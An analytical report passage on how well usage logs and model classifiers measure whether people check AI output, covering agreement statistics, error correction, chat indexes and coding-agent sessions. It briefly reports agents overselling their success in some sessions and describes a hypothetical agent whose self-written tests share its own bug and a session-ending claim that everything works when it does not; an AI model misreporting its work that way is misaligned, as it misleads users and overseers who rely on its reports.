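That study also shows that a provider can use its own conversations to test a model's labels of behavior against human ones. Three people labeled 100 conversations from users who had submitted feedback or bug reports to Anthropic. They agreed with Claude 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84.3% on the type of conversation. A similar test of a checking facet would be far more informative than one on WildChat, although people who report bugs may well check AI output more than most users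 do.

Agreement of 89.8% is weaker evidence of a classifier's accuracy when the behavior is rare. If Claude pushed back in one conversation in ten, a classifier that labeled every conversation "no" would match human labels 90% of the time but miss every case of pushback.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

In their 2025 study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues used categories fixed in advance, which avoided the problem of shifting clusters. Software first removed personal details from each message. A model, GPT-5 mini for most of the labels, then chose from each list of categories. The researchers supplied up to ten earlier messages as context and cut each message off at 5,000 characters. That is long enough for most questions but not for a contract, so the cutoff would remove a user's correction at the bottom of a long pasted document.

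The researchers published most of their prompts, which lets outsiders test them. A test on the blog Thoughtful Technologist used a made-up conversation that was about work until its casual last message, and the work classifier labeled it as not work. That label is arguably correct, since the prompt asks about the last message. The example also shows how much results can depend on whether a study counts messages or conversations. If a user checks the AI's output in one of a conversation's twenty user messages, the rate of checking is 100% by conversation but 5% by message.

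Nobody on the OpenAI team read ChatGPT users' messages, so they too tested their classifiers on WildChat. According to Thoughtful Technologist, they used 149 conversations and reported how well the human labelers agreed with each other as Cohen's or a similar kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each say "yes" to 10% of conversations at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

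Agreement among the human labelers, measured by kappa, was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for "interaction quality", a label for whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction. Of OpenAI's labels, this one comes closest to a user's verdict on the output. Chatterji and colleagues used it to report that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one by July 2025. But people hardly agreed on which interactions were good, so there was no reliable answer to compare the model's labels with.

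Chatterji and colleagues write that they "never directly observe the ground truth", because the categories often concern what the user intended. They treat each label as the best guess a person would make from the same text, and say that the model's guesses correlate highly with people's. Adding an "uncertain" option did not change the overall picture much. OpenAI reuses the prompts in its Signals data, and tells readers to interpret the labels as "inferred behavioral categories". It also adds random noise to the Signals figures to protect privacy. The size of that noise can be calculated from a formula, but measuring the labeling error on ChatGPT's own traffic would require people to read some of it.

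A later study with almost the same name, *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), checked the model's labels on a sample of its own conversations. One author labeled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's answers. The model matched the author on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. The model did worse on the "expressing" category because it also applied that label to requests in which people talked about themselves, so the study treats the category's share as an upper bound.

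Labels for how people treat an AI seem harder to assign accurately. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether each of 100 messages to a model was collaborative or directive. The kappa for their agreement with one another was 0.51, and the classifier's kappa with their majority view was 0.27. Deciding whether a message checks the output is closer to this task than to spotting coursework, so it is reasonable to expect a checking label to do no better until someone shows otherwise.

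### Correcting a reported rate

If researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can correct its total without knowing which labels are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. The reported rate combines the true cases that it catches with the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

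Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels that a language model assigns. "True rate" here means the share of conversations whose text actually shows checking.

Suppose a classifier reports checking in 9% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 5.3%. In 1,000 conversations, about 53 contain a check, and the classifier flags 43 of them. It also flags 47 of the 947 that contain none. More than half of its 90 flags are therefore wrong, even though it labels 94% of all conversations correctly.

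With a specificity of 91%, the classifier would mistakenly flag 90 conversations in 1,000 even if none contained a visible check, so the same 9% would mean that nobody visibly checked.

| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 60% | If it is 80% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| 97% | 10.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| 93% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
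| 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every entry in the table is based on a reported rate of 9%. When a behavior is this uncommon, a few points of specificity affect the estimate more than a large difference in sensitivity, because there are so many conversations without it that can be mislabeled. A specificity of 90% would give a negative estimate of the true rate, which is a sign that the error rates, the reported rate or both are wrong.

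Few published validations are large enough to estimate specificity to within a few percentage points. If human readers find no checks in 100 conversations and the classifier labels 95 of them correctly, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Even with sensitivity fixed at 80%, the true rate behind the 9% could be anywhere from zero to almost 9%. With 1,000 such conversations, the range narrows to between about 3% and 7%. Anthropic's test of its pushback label used 100 conversations in total.

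*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 70%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. A classifier that misses most cases can also report a rate near zero even when cases are common. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that screened the work of AI agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and on one set it reported none. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a classifier is uninformative. A study that finds almost no checking therefore needs to show that its classifier would have detected checking if it were present.

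Researchers must also measure the error rates on conversations like the ones they are studying. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), error rates measured on a convenience sample can make the correction wrong if some kinds of content are harder to classify and the study gives those kinds more weight. WildChat is a convenience sample. If specificity is 95% on WildChat but 91% on Claude's traffic, a researcher who corrects with the WildChat figure will report that 5.3% of users checked when none did.

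Differences between groups can arise in the same way. Suppose 5% of conversations about recipes and 5% of those about contracts contain a check. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% for both, but a specificity of 95% for recipes and 91% for contracts, it will report checks in about 9% of the recipe conversations and 13% of the contract conversations. A reader would conclude that people check AI output about contracts more often. Switching to a new labeling model between two editions of a report could also produce a false trend.

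All of this requires some conversations that people have labeled by hand. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who study the use of language models in economics, argue that researchers can't assess the errors without such a sample, and that the choice of model or prompt can change an estimate dramatically. Researchers who can read the data can also check every flagged message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) did this for two sensitive labels, and confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. This kind of check removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cases that the model missed, because nobody rereads the unflagged messages.

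### Misread text and missing facts

The errors discussed so far occur when the model misreads text. For example, the manager asks whether her clause survives early termination, and Claude labels the message as a request for more drafting. A better model or a clearer question might prevent such errors, and the correction formula can adjust the total for them.

When the manager asks her lawyer instead, Claude may label the conversation as showing no check. That label would be accurate for the transcript, which doesn't include what she asked the lawyer. A classifier with perfect sensitivity and specificity would still miss the check, because both measures compare its label with what a careful person would conclude from the same transcript.

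*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of whether ChatGPT-style conversations got their task done, ran into both problems. Its two authors read 300 WildChat conversations and judged each task completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of only 0.25. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one author and 0.12 with the other. Some of the disagreement came from the definition, since the authors found that the model was mostly picking up whether there was a concrete task to complete, and a conversation consisting of "Hi" has none. But a transcript also often ends with an answer and no reply, and then even a careful reader can't tell whether the answer solved the user's problem.

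When people often disagree about labels, the definition may be vague or the text may contain too little information, but high agreement doesn't establish whether the user checked the output. Ten people could all agree that the manager's conversation shows no checking, even though her lawyer reviewed the draft. Conversations with no sign of checking are easy to label consistently, so a study with many of them can report excellent agreement while providing very little evidence about whether people check.

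Asking the model to guess what happened afterward would make things worse. Claude might answer "yes" for contracts and "no" for recipes on the assumption that people usually get legal text reviewed. Those guesses could be right on average, but anyone who used them to find out whether people check contracts more than recipes would just get the model's assumption back. OpenAI's *GPT as a measurement tool* calls the quality these guesses lack "directness", meaning that a measurement comes from the content itself and not from cues that happen to correlate with the answer.

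Suppose the classifier that found 150 checks in the log of 1,000 conversations correctly labels 80% of conversations with a check (its sensitivity) and 95% of those without one (its specificity). Correcting for its errors lowers the minimum checking rate from 15% to about 13%. If its specificity were 90%, the minimum would be about 7%.

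## Signs of checking inside chat conversations

The log with 150 checks in 1,000 conversations was hypothetical. Two studies come closest to giving real figures for chat. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index counts particular things that users typed, and a Stanford study classifies how users treated Claude's output. Both found that users did a lot to shape what Claude wrote, but people can do that without checking whether it is right.

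### How often users question Claude

Anthropic drew the index's 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A screener removed greetings, one-word exchanges, test messages and small talk. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4 to label each conversation yes or no for each of the 11 behaviors separately, so one conversation could count toward several. For seven of the behaviors, Anthropic also compared conversations in which Claude made an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, with the rest.

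| Behavior | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarifies the goal | 51.1% | 64% | 49.3% |
| Gives examples of a good result | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specifies format and structure | 30% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Sets how Claude should interact | 30% | – | – |
| States a preferred tone and style | 22.7% | – | – |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21% |
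| Defines the audience | 17.6% | – | – |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13% | 16.2% |
| Consults Claude on the approach first | 10.1% | – | – |
| Checks facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users can iterate without checking the output. Anthropic counts iteration when a user builds on earlier exchanges instead of taking the first response and moving on, so even asking for a shorter clause counts. The sample also contained only conversations with several exchanges, in which users almost inevitably build on what came before to some extent.

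The three evaluation behaviors (identifying missing context, questioning Claude's reasoning and checking facts) were much less common. Between 20.3% and 44.8% of conversations showed at least one, depending on how much the behaviors overlap.

Even these aren't all checks. A user who identifies missing context may just be telling Claude something they forgot to mention. Another behavior's full name is "questions when AI reasoning doesn't hold up", so a user who follows sound reasoning closely and finds nothing wrong may not count. The rate of this behavior depends on how often Claude reasons badly as well as on how alert its users are. If the rate fell to 10% in a later edition, a better model could explain the whole drop.

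The index's 8.7% also excludes conversations in which the user leaves after the first answer and so never questions it in the chat. If such conversations made up half of all Claude chats, users would visibly check facts in only about 4% of the total.

Anthropic assessed reliability by comparing results across days of the week and six languages. Most behaviors varied by 1 to 5 points between days and by 3 points or fewer between languages. This suggests that the averages don't depend on one unusual day, but it doesn't test the classifiers, because a classifier that mislabels polite questions as fact-checks will do so every day. Anthropic's staff read 200 chats that the screener had removed and concluded that such chats didn't qualify for any of the behaviors. Reading 200 chats that the screener had kept would have given a first estimate of the classifiers' error rates.

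### Why users ask fewer questions about artifacts

About one conversation in eight produced an artifact. In these conversations, users gave Claude more direction but were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question its reasoning (3.1). Fact-checking fell the most proportionally, by about 40%. Sampling error can't account for any of the three gaps, although users checked facts in only about 66 of the conversations with artifacts (5.5%).

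A lack of iteration doesn't explain the gaps either. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with iteration and 3.2% of those without, and iteration was more common in conversations with an artifact. Based on this difference in iteration alone, we would expect users to question Claude's reasoning about 1.4 percentage points *more* often in conversations with an artifact.

Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may see a polished result and treat it as finished. Artifacts may come from tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing an interface. Or users may check artifacts outside the chat.

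The difference in tasks could explain the steep drop in fact-checking, because a game or a web page may contain hardly any facts to check. It explains the drop in questions about reasoning less well, since code depends on reasoning throughout. Anthropic could test this explanation by comparing conversations on the same subject, such as legal conversations with and without a document.

Checking outside the chat could produce the entire gap. Suppose users check facts in 30% of conversations, both with and without an artifact. The published figures would then follow if about 31% of that checking were visible in conversations without an artifact and 18% in those with one. A difference of that size is easy to believe, because people can run a script or send a document to someone, whereas the most convenient way to test an explanation in a chat window is often to ask another question.

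Surveys also suggest that people do a lot of their checking outside the chat. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and 47.7% said the same of work-related output. Participants were describing their own habits, perhaps generously, and many conversations contain no facts to verify, so the 68.0% and the 8.7% aren't directly comparable. But even if participants exaggerated a good deal, they would have to do much of their checking outside the chat.

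The gap might also come from differences between users. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tracked whether participants visited other web pages to verify a chatbot's answers, and found that the most important factor was the participant's own tendency to verify. The Fluency Index compares conversations, so if people who build apps are less inclined to ask questions than people who ask about history, the artifact itself may have no effect. In the same experiment, participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to visit non-AI sources. If people generally do this, the checks prompted by serious doubt are among the least likely to appear in a chat log.

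Polished output may plausibly lead users to check less, but the index didn't measure how polished the output looked. Testing this would require an experiment that gives users the same content in plain and polished versions. The classifier alone could also have produced the gap if it raised more false alarms in one kind of conversation than in the other, as in the earlier comparison of recipes and contracts.

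The finding covers only the 12.3% of conversations that contained an artifact under the Fluency Index's narrow definition. Anthropic (2026) counted artifacts in 93% of conversations using the broader definition in the June Economic Index.

### How users reply to checkable claims

Public collections of chats allow a closer test because researchers can read them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly. Biswas and Lin paired each AI response with the user's next message and had a model classify that message. "Checking" meant asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation. "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or proposing a correction or alternative, and "accepting" meant continuing without checking or challenging.

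Users checked or challenged what the AI said in 28.7% of their 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation they could have checked. Those checking or challenging replies made up about 22% of all replies in the study. The 28.7% figure is much higher than the Fluency Index's 8.7%, largely because it counts any dispute and excludes replies to text with nothing to check.

One person then read 200 messages that the model had labeled as checking and 200 that it had labeled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively. If at least 89% of the flagged replies are genuine, users visibly questioned or disputed the AI in at least a quarter of the replies to checkable claims. The true rate could be higher, because nobody measured how many cases the model missed. This minimum also depends on one reader's judgment, and people who share their chats may not be typical.

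Biswas and Lin had to leave out any AI response that the user didn't answer. The excluded responses usually include the last one in a conversation, which is often the version the user ends up using. A user might question four drafts and then use the fifth without reading it, and the study would have evidence only about the first four.

A reply that follows a check made outside the chat can be labelled either challenging or accepting. If the manager's lawyer finds a fault in the supplier clause and the manager returns to the chat with a correction, her reply is challenging, but if the lawyer approves the clause and she asks for the next one, it is accepting. The records also don't show whether users clicked on a source. Only 1.33% of the responses that users were replying to contained a written web address, so clicks on links can't explain much of the lack of visible checking in these collections.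 Clicks could matter more in products that routinely cite sources, where a user can check a claim by opening a link instead of asking a question.

### The Stanford facet on engagement

The Stanford group from Anthropic's pilot published its full results in November as *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote facets that Anthropic ran on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May. For one facet, the model must choose one of six answers to the question "how does the user engage with and adopt the AI's output".

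| Label | What the instructions say, in brief | A conversation that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | The user appears to copy or use the output without follow-up questions or changes, and may say thanks | The manager takes the draft to her lawyer |
| Understand | The user asks for explanation or detail but doesn't yet change the output | Someone asks what "indemnify" means, then signs |
| Adapt | The user adapts the output significantly to their own context, perhaps by refining it with Claude | A colleague asks for a version suited to small suppliers and pastes it unread |
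| Critique | The user is critical and asks for targeted changes | Someone notices that the clause names the wrong party |
| Reject | The user visibly disengages from the output | A programmer runs the code, finds that it fails and gives up on it |
| Not applicable | There is no output to engage with, or the transcript doesn't show how the user engaged | A conversation that stops after the draft, read strictly |

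The manager checked her clause carefully and her colleague checked nothing, but the model could label her conversation "direct use" and his "adapt". Anyone who used these labels to measure care would wrongly conclude that he was more careful.

The paper's examples, from WildChat, show that this can happen easily. In the example of direct use, a user asks for a story about a battle between two characters, the AI writes it, and the conversation ends. The stated reason for the label is that the user didn't correct or adapt the story, but nothing in the transcript shows that the user copied, used or even read it. In this report's terms, this is a silent conversation, and "not applicable" would have been the safer label.

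In the example of adapting, a user asks for a comic video about "the NK". The AI writes a script about North Korea, and the user explains that NK stands for Night King, a character in *Game of Thrones*. The AI then writes a new script. The user evidently read enough of the first script to see that it was about the wrong subject, but the conversation doesn't show what they did with the second.

Among these examples, the clearest case of a user testing output outside the chat is in the "reject" category. A user who wants a Firefox extension reports that a file from GitHub worked and the AI's didn't. An analyst who counted only "critique" as checking would miss this case.

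### What changes as the stakes rise

Another facet sorts conversations into four tiers by how hard mistakes would be to undo, who would see them and how much damage they could do. "Ephemeral" tasks are private and easy to reverse, while "high-stakes" ones are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal effects. "Operational" and "consequential" tasks lie in between. The model classified 34% of conversations as having no task with clear stakes, so comparisons between tiers cover about two-thirds of the sample.

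Direct use falls steadily from 21% of ephemeral conversations to 13% of high-stakes ones. Adapting is the most common label in every tier, at 46%, 49%, 60% and 52% from lowest to highest stakes. Shao and colleagues conclude that people rework AI output, and do so more when the stakes are higher.

The figures could also reflect conversation length. High-stakes conversations average 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones. A contract takes more explaining than a birthday message, so users have more to add after the first draft. Each addition makes the "direct use" label less likely, because its definition rules out follow-up questions and changes. Direct use could therefore fall from 21% to 13% even if people checked contracts and birthday messages equally often. Comparing conversations of equal length would help separate these explanations, though it would also remove any extra length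 that came from checking.

The model also rated stakes and engagement from the same text. A long, detailed conversation about a contract contains more evidence both that the task is serious and that the user reworked the draft. Some of the association between stakes and engagement could come from that extra detail.

The figures for high-stakes work are also hard to interpret. From the consequential to the high-stakes tier, adapting drops from 60% to 52%, while asking for explanations rises from 11% to 21%. The paper's results section describes high-stakes tasks as those where users "scrutinize output most closely before relying on it", but its conclusion treats the same shift as a possible weakening of human oversight. Both readings are reasonable, because someone who asks what a clause means may be testing it or may be about to accept Claude's explanation without checking it, and the label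 "understand" covers both cases.

The study's finding that people lead the work in 72% of conversations is similarly weak evidence of oversight. Under the labeling instructions, this means that the AI requires human input to complete the task successfully. A conversation in which a manager supplies the names of the parties fits that description whether or not she reads the clause.

### Edits after the conversation ends

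In a footnote, Shao and colleagues say that unmodified use is probably even lower than their figures suggest, because people may edit the output after leaving Claude. This is right about many conversations labeled direct use, since some of those users will change the text in Word and others will never use it.

But conversations labeled "adapt" call for the opposite correction, because a user may ask for three revisions and then use the last version exactly as Claude wrote it. The footnote is correct if "unmodified use" means using Claude's *first* response unchanged, but if it means using the *final* version unchanged, the true share could be well above 13%.

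An analyst who counts adapt conversations as checked and direct-use conversations as unchecked could overestimate or underestimate checking. Out of 1,000 high-stakes conversations, about 130 are direct use and 520 are adapt, so the analyst would count 520 of these 650 as checked. If lawyers reviewed the output in 100 of the direct-use conversations and users pasted it unread in 50 of the adapt conversations, the true number would be 570. If lawyers reviewed only 30 and users pasted 200 unread, it would be 350. Because adapt is four times as common as direct use, unread pasting in a quarter of adapt conversations would cancel out checking in every direct-use conversation.

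### A test on ten conversations

Shao and colleagues tested each facet by labeling ten randomly chosen WildChat conversations by hand and comparing their labels with Claude Haiku 4.5's. Initial agreement was 56%, presumably an average over several facets, since agreement on ten conversations can only be a multiple of 10%. They then refined the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all of the sampled conversations.

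The 100% shows that the researchers managed to fit the wording to those ten cases. It doesn't show how the facet performs on new ones. Even ten correct labels out of ten *fresh* conversations would be weak evidence. If *a* is the facet's true accuracy, the chance of ten correct labels in a row is

*a* × *a* × … × *a* = *a*^10

A model with an accuracy of 69% would have about a 2.4% chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score would rule out only accuracies below about 69% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out accuracies below 95%, the model would have to label 72 fresh conversations without a mistake.

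Ten conversations are also too few to test six labels. Users rejected the output in 1–2% of Claude conversations, and even at 2%, a sample of ten has less than a one-in-five chance of including a rejection. The test may therefore provide no information about the rejection label.

The researchers then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see how evenly the answers spread across the options. They measured this with normalized entropy, *H* / log *K*, where *H* is the entropy of the answers and *K* is the number of options. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The engagement facet scored 0.80, so the model was using several labels. But a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1, so normalized entropy does not measure accuracy.

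Shao and colleagues say they couldn't validate the labels on Claude's own traffic, and they expect "a small number" of errors. The test provides no evidence that the number is small. If even one label in ten were wrong, the errors would exceed the difference between ephemeral and high-stakes direct use, which is eight conversations in every hundred.

The share labeled "not applicable" would help readers judge how often the model's answer was that it couldn't tell, but the paper reports results only for the other five labels. It lists the facet's coverage as 100%, but that figure counts any answer, including "not applicable". In the high-stakes tier, "direct use", "understand", "adapt" and "reject" add up to about 87%. That leaves at most about 13% for "critique" and "not applicable" together if the percentages are of all conversations in the tier, as the paper's description suggests. If they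 exclude conversations labeled "not applicable", the figures set no limit on that label's share.

### "Validation" in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index places each conversation in one of five patterns of collaboration: directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation or learning. Validation sounds closest to checking. In the March 2026 edition, which covers usage in February, Anthropic (2026) reports a small increase in validation on Claude.ai. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of that edition, gives the shares as 4.4% for newer users and between 5% and 6% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The overall share was therefore about 5%. The June edition concentrates on the share of automated use instead.

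The 5% covers conversations in which a person brings work and Claude looks for problems with it, so it doesn't measure how often people validate Claude's work. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) describes the group of patterns that includes validation as learning, iterating on a task or getting feedback from Claude, and validation is the feedback part. If the manager wrote the clause herself and asked Claude to find loopholes, that would be validation. But if Claude wrote it and she looked for the loopholes, her check would probably count as task iteration, or leave no trace if she did it on paper.

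Some conversations in the validation category will still be checks of AI output. People can paste a ChatGPT draft into Claude and ask whether it is sound, but the log may not show who or what wrote the draft. The category therefore includes an unknown amount of checking of other companies' AI output. It also leaves out most checking of Claude's own output.

The Economic Index and the Stanford study can also give the same conversation labels that sound like opposites. Anthropic counts the request for a more casual email as automated use, but the Stanford facet could label it "adapt", which the study describes as active engagement. Neither label shows whether the user read the email before sending it.

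### Conclusions that the labels can support

The best evidence of checking in a chat log is a specific objection. If a user writes that a clause names the wrong party, they must have read that clause and compared it with something they knew. The Stanford data on friction, which covers misunderstandings and wrong outputs, are closer to this kind of evidence than the engagement labels are. Friction occurred in 49.7% of conversations, and the classifying model linked 8.3% of those cases, or about 4% of all conversations, to a hallucination, meaning something false that Claude had made up. The user presumably noticed the mistake in many of these conversations, but in others the classifying model may have detected a mistake that the user missed.

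Researchers can use counts of such objections to estimate a minimum rate of checking if they also know the classifier's false-alarm rate. Biswas and Lin's figure of about a quarter meets that condition for public chats, although only one person did the reading. The Fluency Index's 8.7% doesn't yet, because the index doesn't report a false-alarm rate for its fact-checking classifier.

Comparisons between groups also assume that the same fraction of checking is visible in each group. This is doubtful when comparing code with explanations, since people can run code outside the chat. It is more reasonable when both groups ask for the same kind of document in the same product. It would be more reasonable still if Anthropic showed a random subset of users a prompt to question the answer and then counted their objections, although the prompt might also lead people to check in the chat when they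 would otherwise have checked elsewhere.

The Stanford results would be safer to interpret if "direct use" were called "no visible follow-up" and "adapt" were called "asked for or made changes". The main finding would then be that the share of conversations with no visible follow-up falls from 21% to 13% as stakes rise, while requests for changes remain the most common pattern. If the labels are accurate, the transcripts support that finding without any assumption about what users did after they left.

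## Signs of checking in coding-agent sessions

Coding-agent logs often include testing that is mostly missing from chat logs. A programmer who gets a script from a chatbot has to take it out of the chat to run it, and the provider can't see what happens next. A coding agent runs the script within the session, so if the script fails, the log contains the error message, the agent's fix and the second attempt. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists structured records of each prompt, error and tool result.

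In many of these records, though, the agent did the testing. Anyone who uses them to estimate how much people check has to work out whether a person was involved in each test, approval or commit, and what that person looked at.

### Passing tests and commits

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code for a function that calculates late-payment charges. Claude writes the function and six tests, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. The contract charges interest from the due date, but Claude assumed the invoice date in both the function and the tests. The tests pass because they contain the same mistake as the function, and the developer may not have read either.

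The log is much better evidence of checking if the developer supplies the expected answer. If she writes that the charge on one invoice should be $31.50 and asks Claude to try it, a person has chosen a case and worked out the right result. Tests her team wrote before the session are weaker evidence than this but stronger than tests the agent wrote, because people decided what the code must do, though perhaps nobody looked at this particular change. An analyst who counts test runs should separate them by who wrote the expected results. The transcript will often show this, since it records the files the agent created.

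A commit is weaker evidence of checking than a test. It shows that a person or the agent saved the code at that point, but programmers often commit unfinished work, and they often have the agent do it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them publicly. About one prompt in eight was mainly about git, the software that manages commits. *SWE-chat* warns that agent-written code may survive into later commits because of "lower user scrutiny".

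### Approvals

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. Because a user approves a command before it runs, the approval is at best evidence that they thought the command was safe, not that they checked the result.

Approval of a permission prompt often doesn't show that the user checked the command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment, where it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

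Testers have less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk, so developers may do better than 13.6%. But they would have to do far better for an approval to be good evidence of reading. Low stakes also don't explain why the testers got worse as they saw more prompts. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the study.

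Users seem to look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan usually takes some reading, but the user can't be checking the code, because it doesn't exist yet.

Many actions go ahead without anyone approving them individually. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork distinguishes permanent from temporary approvals. A permanent approval presumably covers later commands that the user never sees, so one click could account for many entries marked "accept".

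On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users had already set another default. In this mode, a classifier screens each action and blocks the risky ones. Any fall in manual approvals after that will largely reflect the new default. The people who still approve by hand will increasingly be those who chose to, and they may be more careful than the average user was before the change.

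### Interruptions and objections

Users can also stop the agent while it is working, which shows that they are present and want something to change. For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading any code. In 7% of cases the user wanted to take the next step personally, for example by testing the code by hand, which the log won't record.

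Most objections come after the agent has finished. In the SWE-chat data, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they used their next message to correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. An analyst who counted only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of these objections. The timing makes sense because the median turn in the February study lasted around 45 seconds, leaving users little time to read anything before the agent stopped.

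The 46% is high, but it measures how often users visibly react, not how often they check. A user who reports that the program crashes has probably run it, but one who "corrects" the color of a button may have looked at nothing else. Baumann and colleagues point out that developers who install a tool to publish their sessions are early adopters. Such developers may also be unusually particular about their code.

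### Judged and verified success

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic left out automated pipelines and Claude Code running inside other companies' editors, partly because it can't see those sessions from start to finish.

The study measures success in two ways. For *judged success*, a model uses the whole transcript to classify the person's outcome as success, partial success, failure or no clear goal. Two more classifiers rate the evidence in the transcript for success and for failure. *Verified success* requires a classification of success and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing test. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal from this part of the analysis.

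The model also rated how expert the user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which reconciliation rules the script must follow.

| Outcome | Users rated novice | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate up |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate up |
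| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate up |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

"Trouble" means evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing a line of code. Anthropic got these rates by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, from users in the same broad occupational group.

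None of the rates measures whether people check Claude's output, because Claude can produce the hard sign by passing tests it wrote itself. Breaking the rates down by type of sign would help a great deal, because only the user's confirmation has to involve a person. Anthropic also can't tell "whether code written in a session is actually used or discarded thereafter".

The classifiers have passed some tests, but these provide little evidence that the success ratings are accurate. The labels for code work agreed with the telemetry over 90% of the time, which can't support the success ratings because the telemetry would also show code changes if Claude wrote a broken function.

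Anthropic's appendix compares the classifiers with a strong reference model, which agreed with them "on the majority of sessions". That could mean 55% or 95%, which would justify very different levels of trust. Both models can also make the same mistake, for example by treating Claude's claim at the end of a session that everything works as true when it isn't. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organization Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, so overselling is probably a minor source of error. Mistakes that neither Claude nor the user noticed could be much more common.

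Anthropic says that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Still, Baumann and colleagues had two people rate the success of 100 sessions, and used human labels to choose the models that annotated the rest. The average human score was at least 50 out of 100 in 88 of those sessions, and the model scored 87.5% of the whole collection that high. Similar totals don't prove that the model was right about individual sessions. Anthropic says its appendix contains the full text of its classifiers, so outsiders could run them on SWE-chat and compare the results with human labels for each session.

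### How the expertise rating overlaps with success

The model rates users' expertise by how precisely they frame their directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they tend to correct Claude or the other way around. Including verification requests in the rating creates a problem for the comparison with verified success. A user who asks Claude to run the tests is likely to get a higher expertise rating, and the same request makes a passing test more likely to appear in the transcript.

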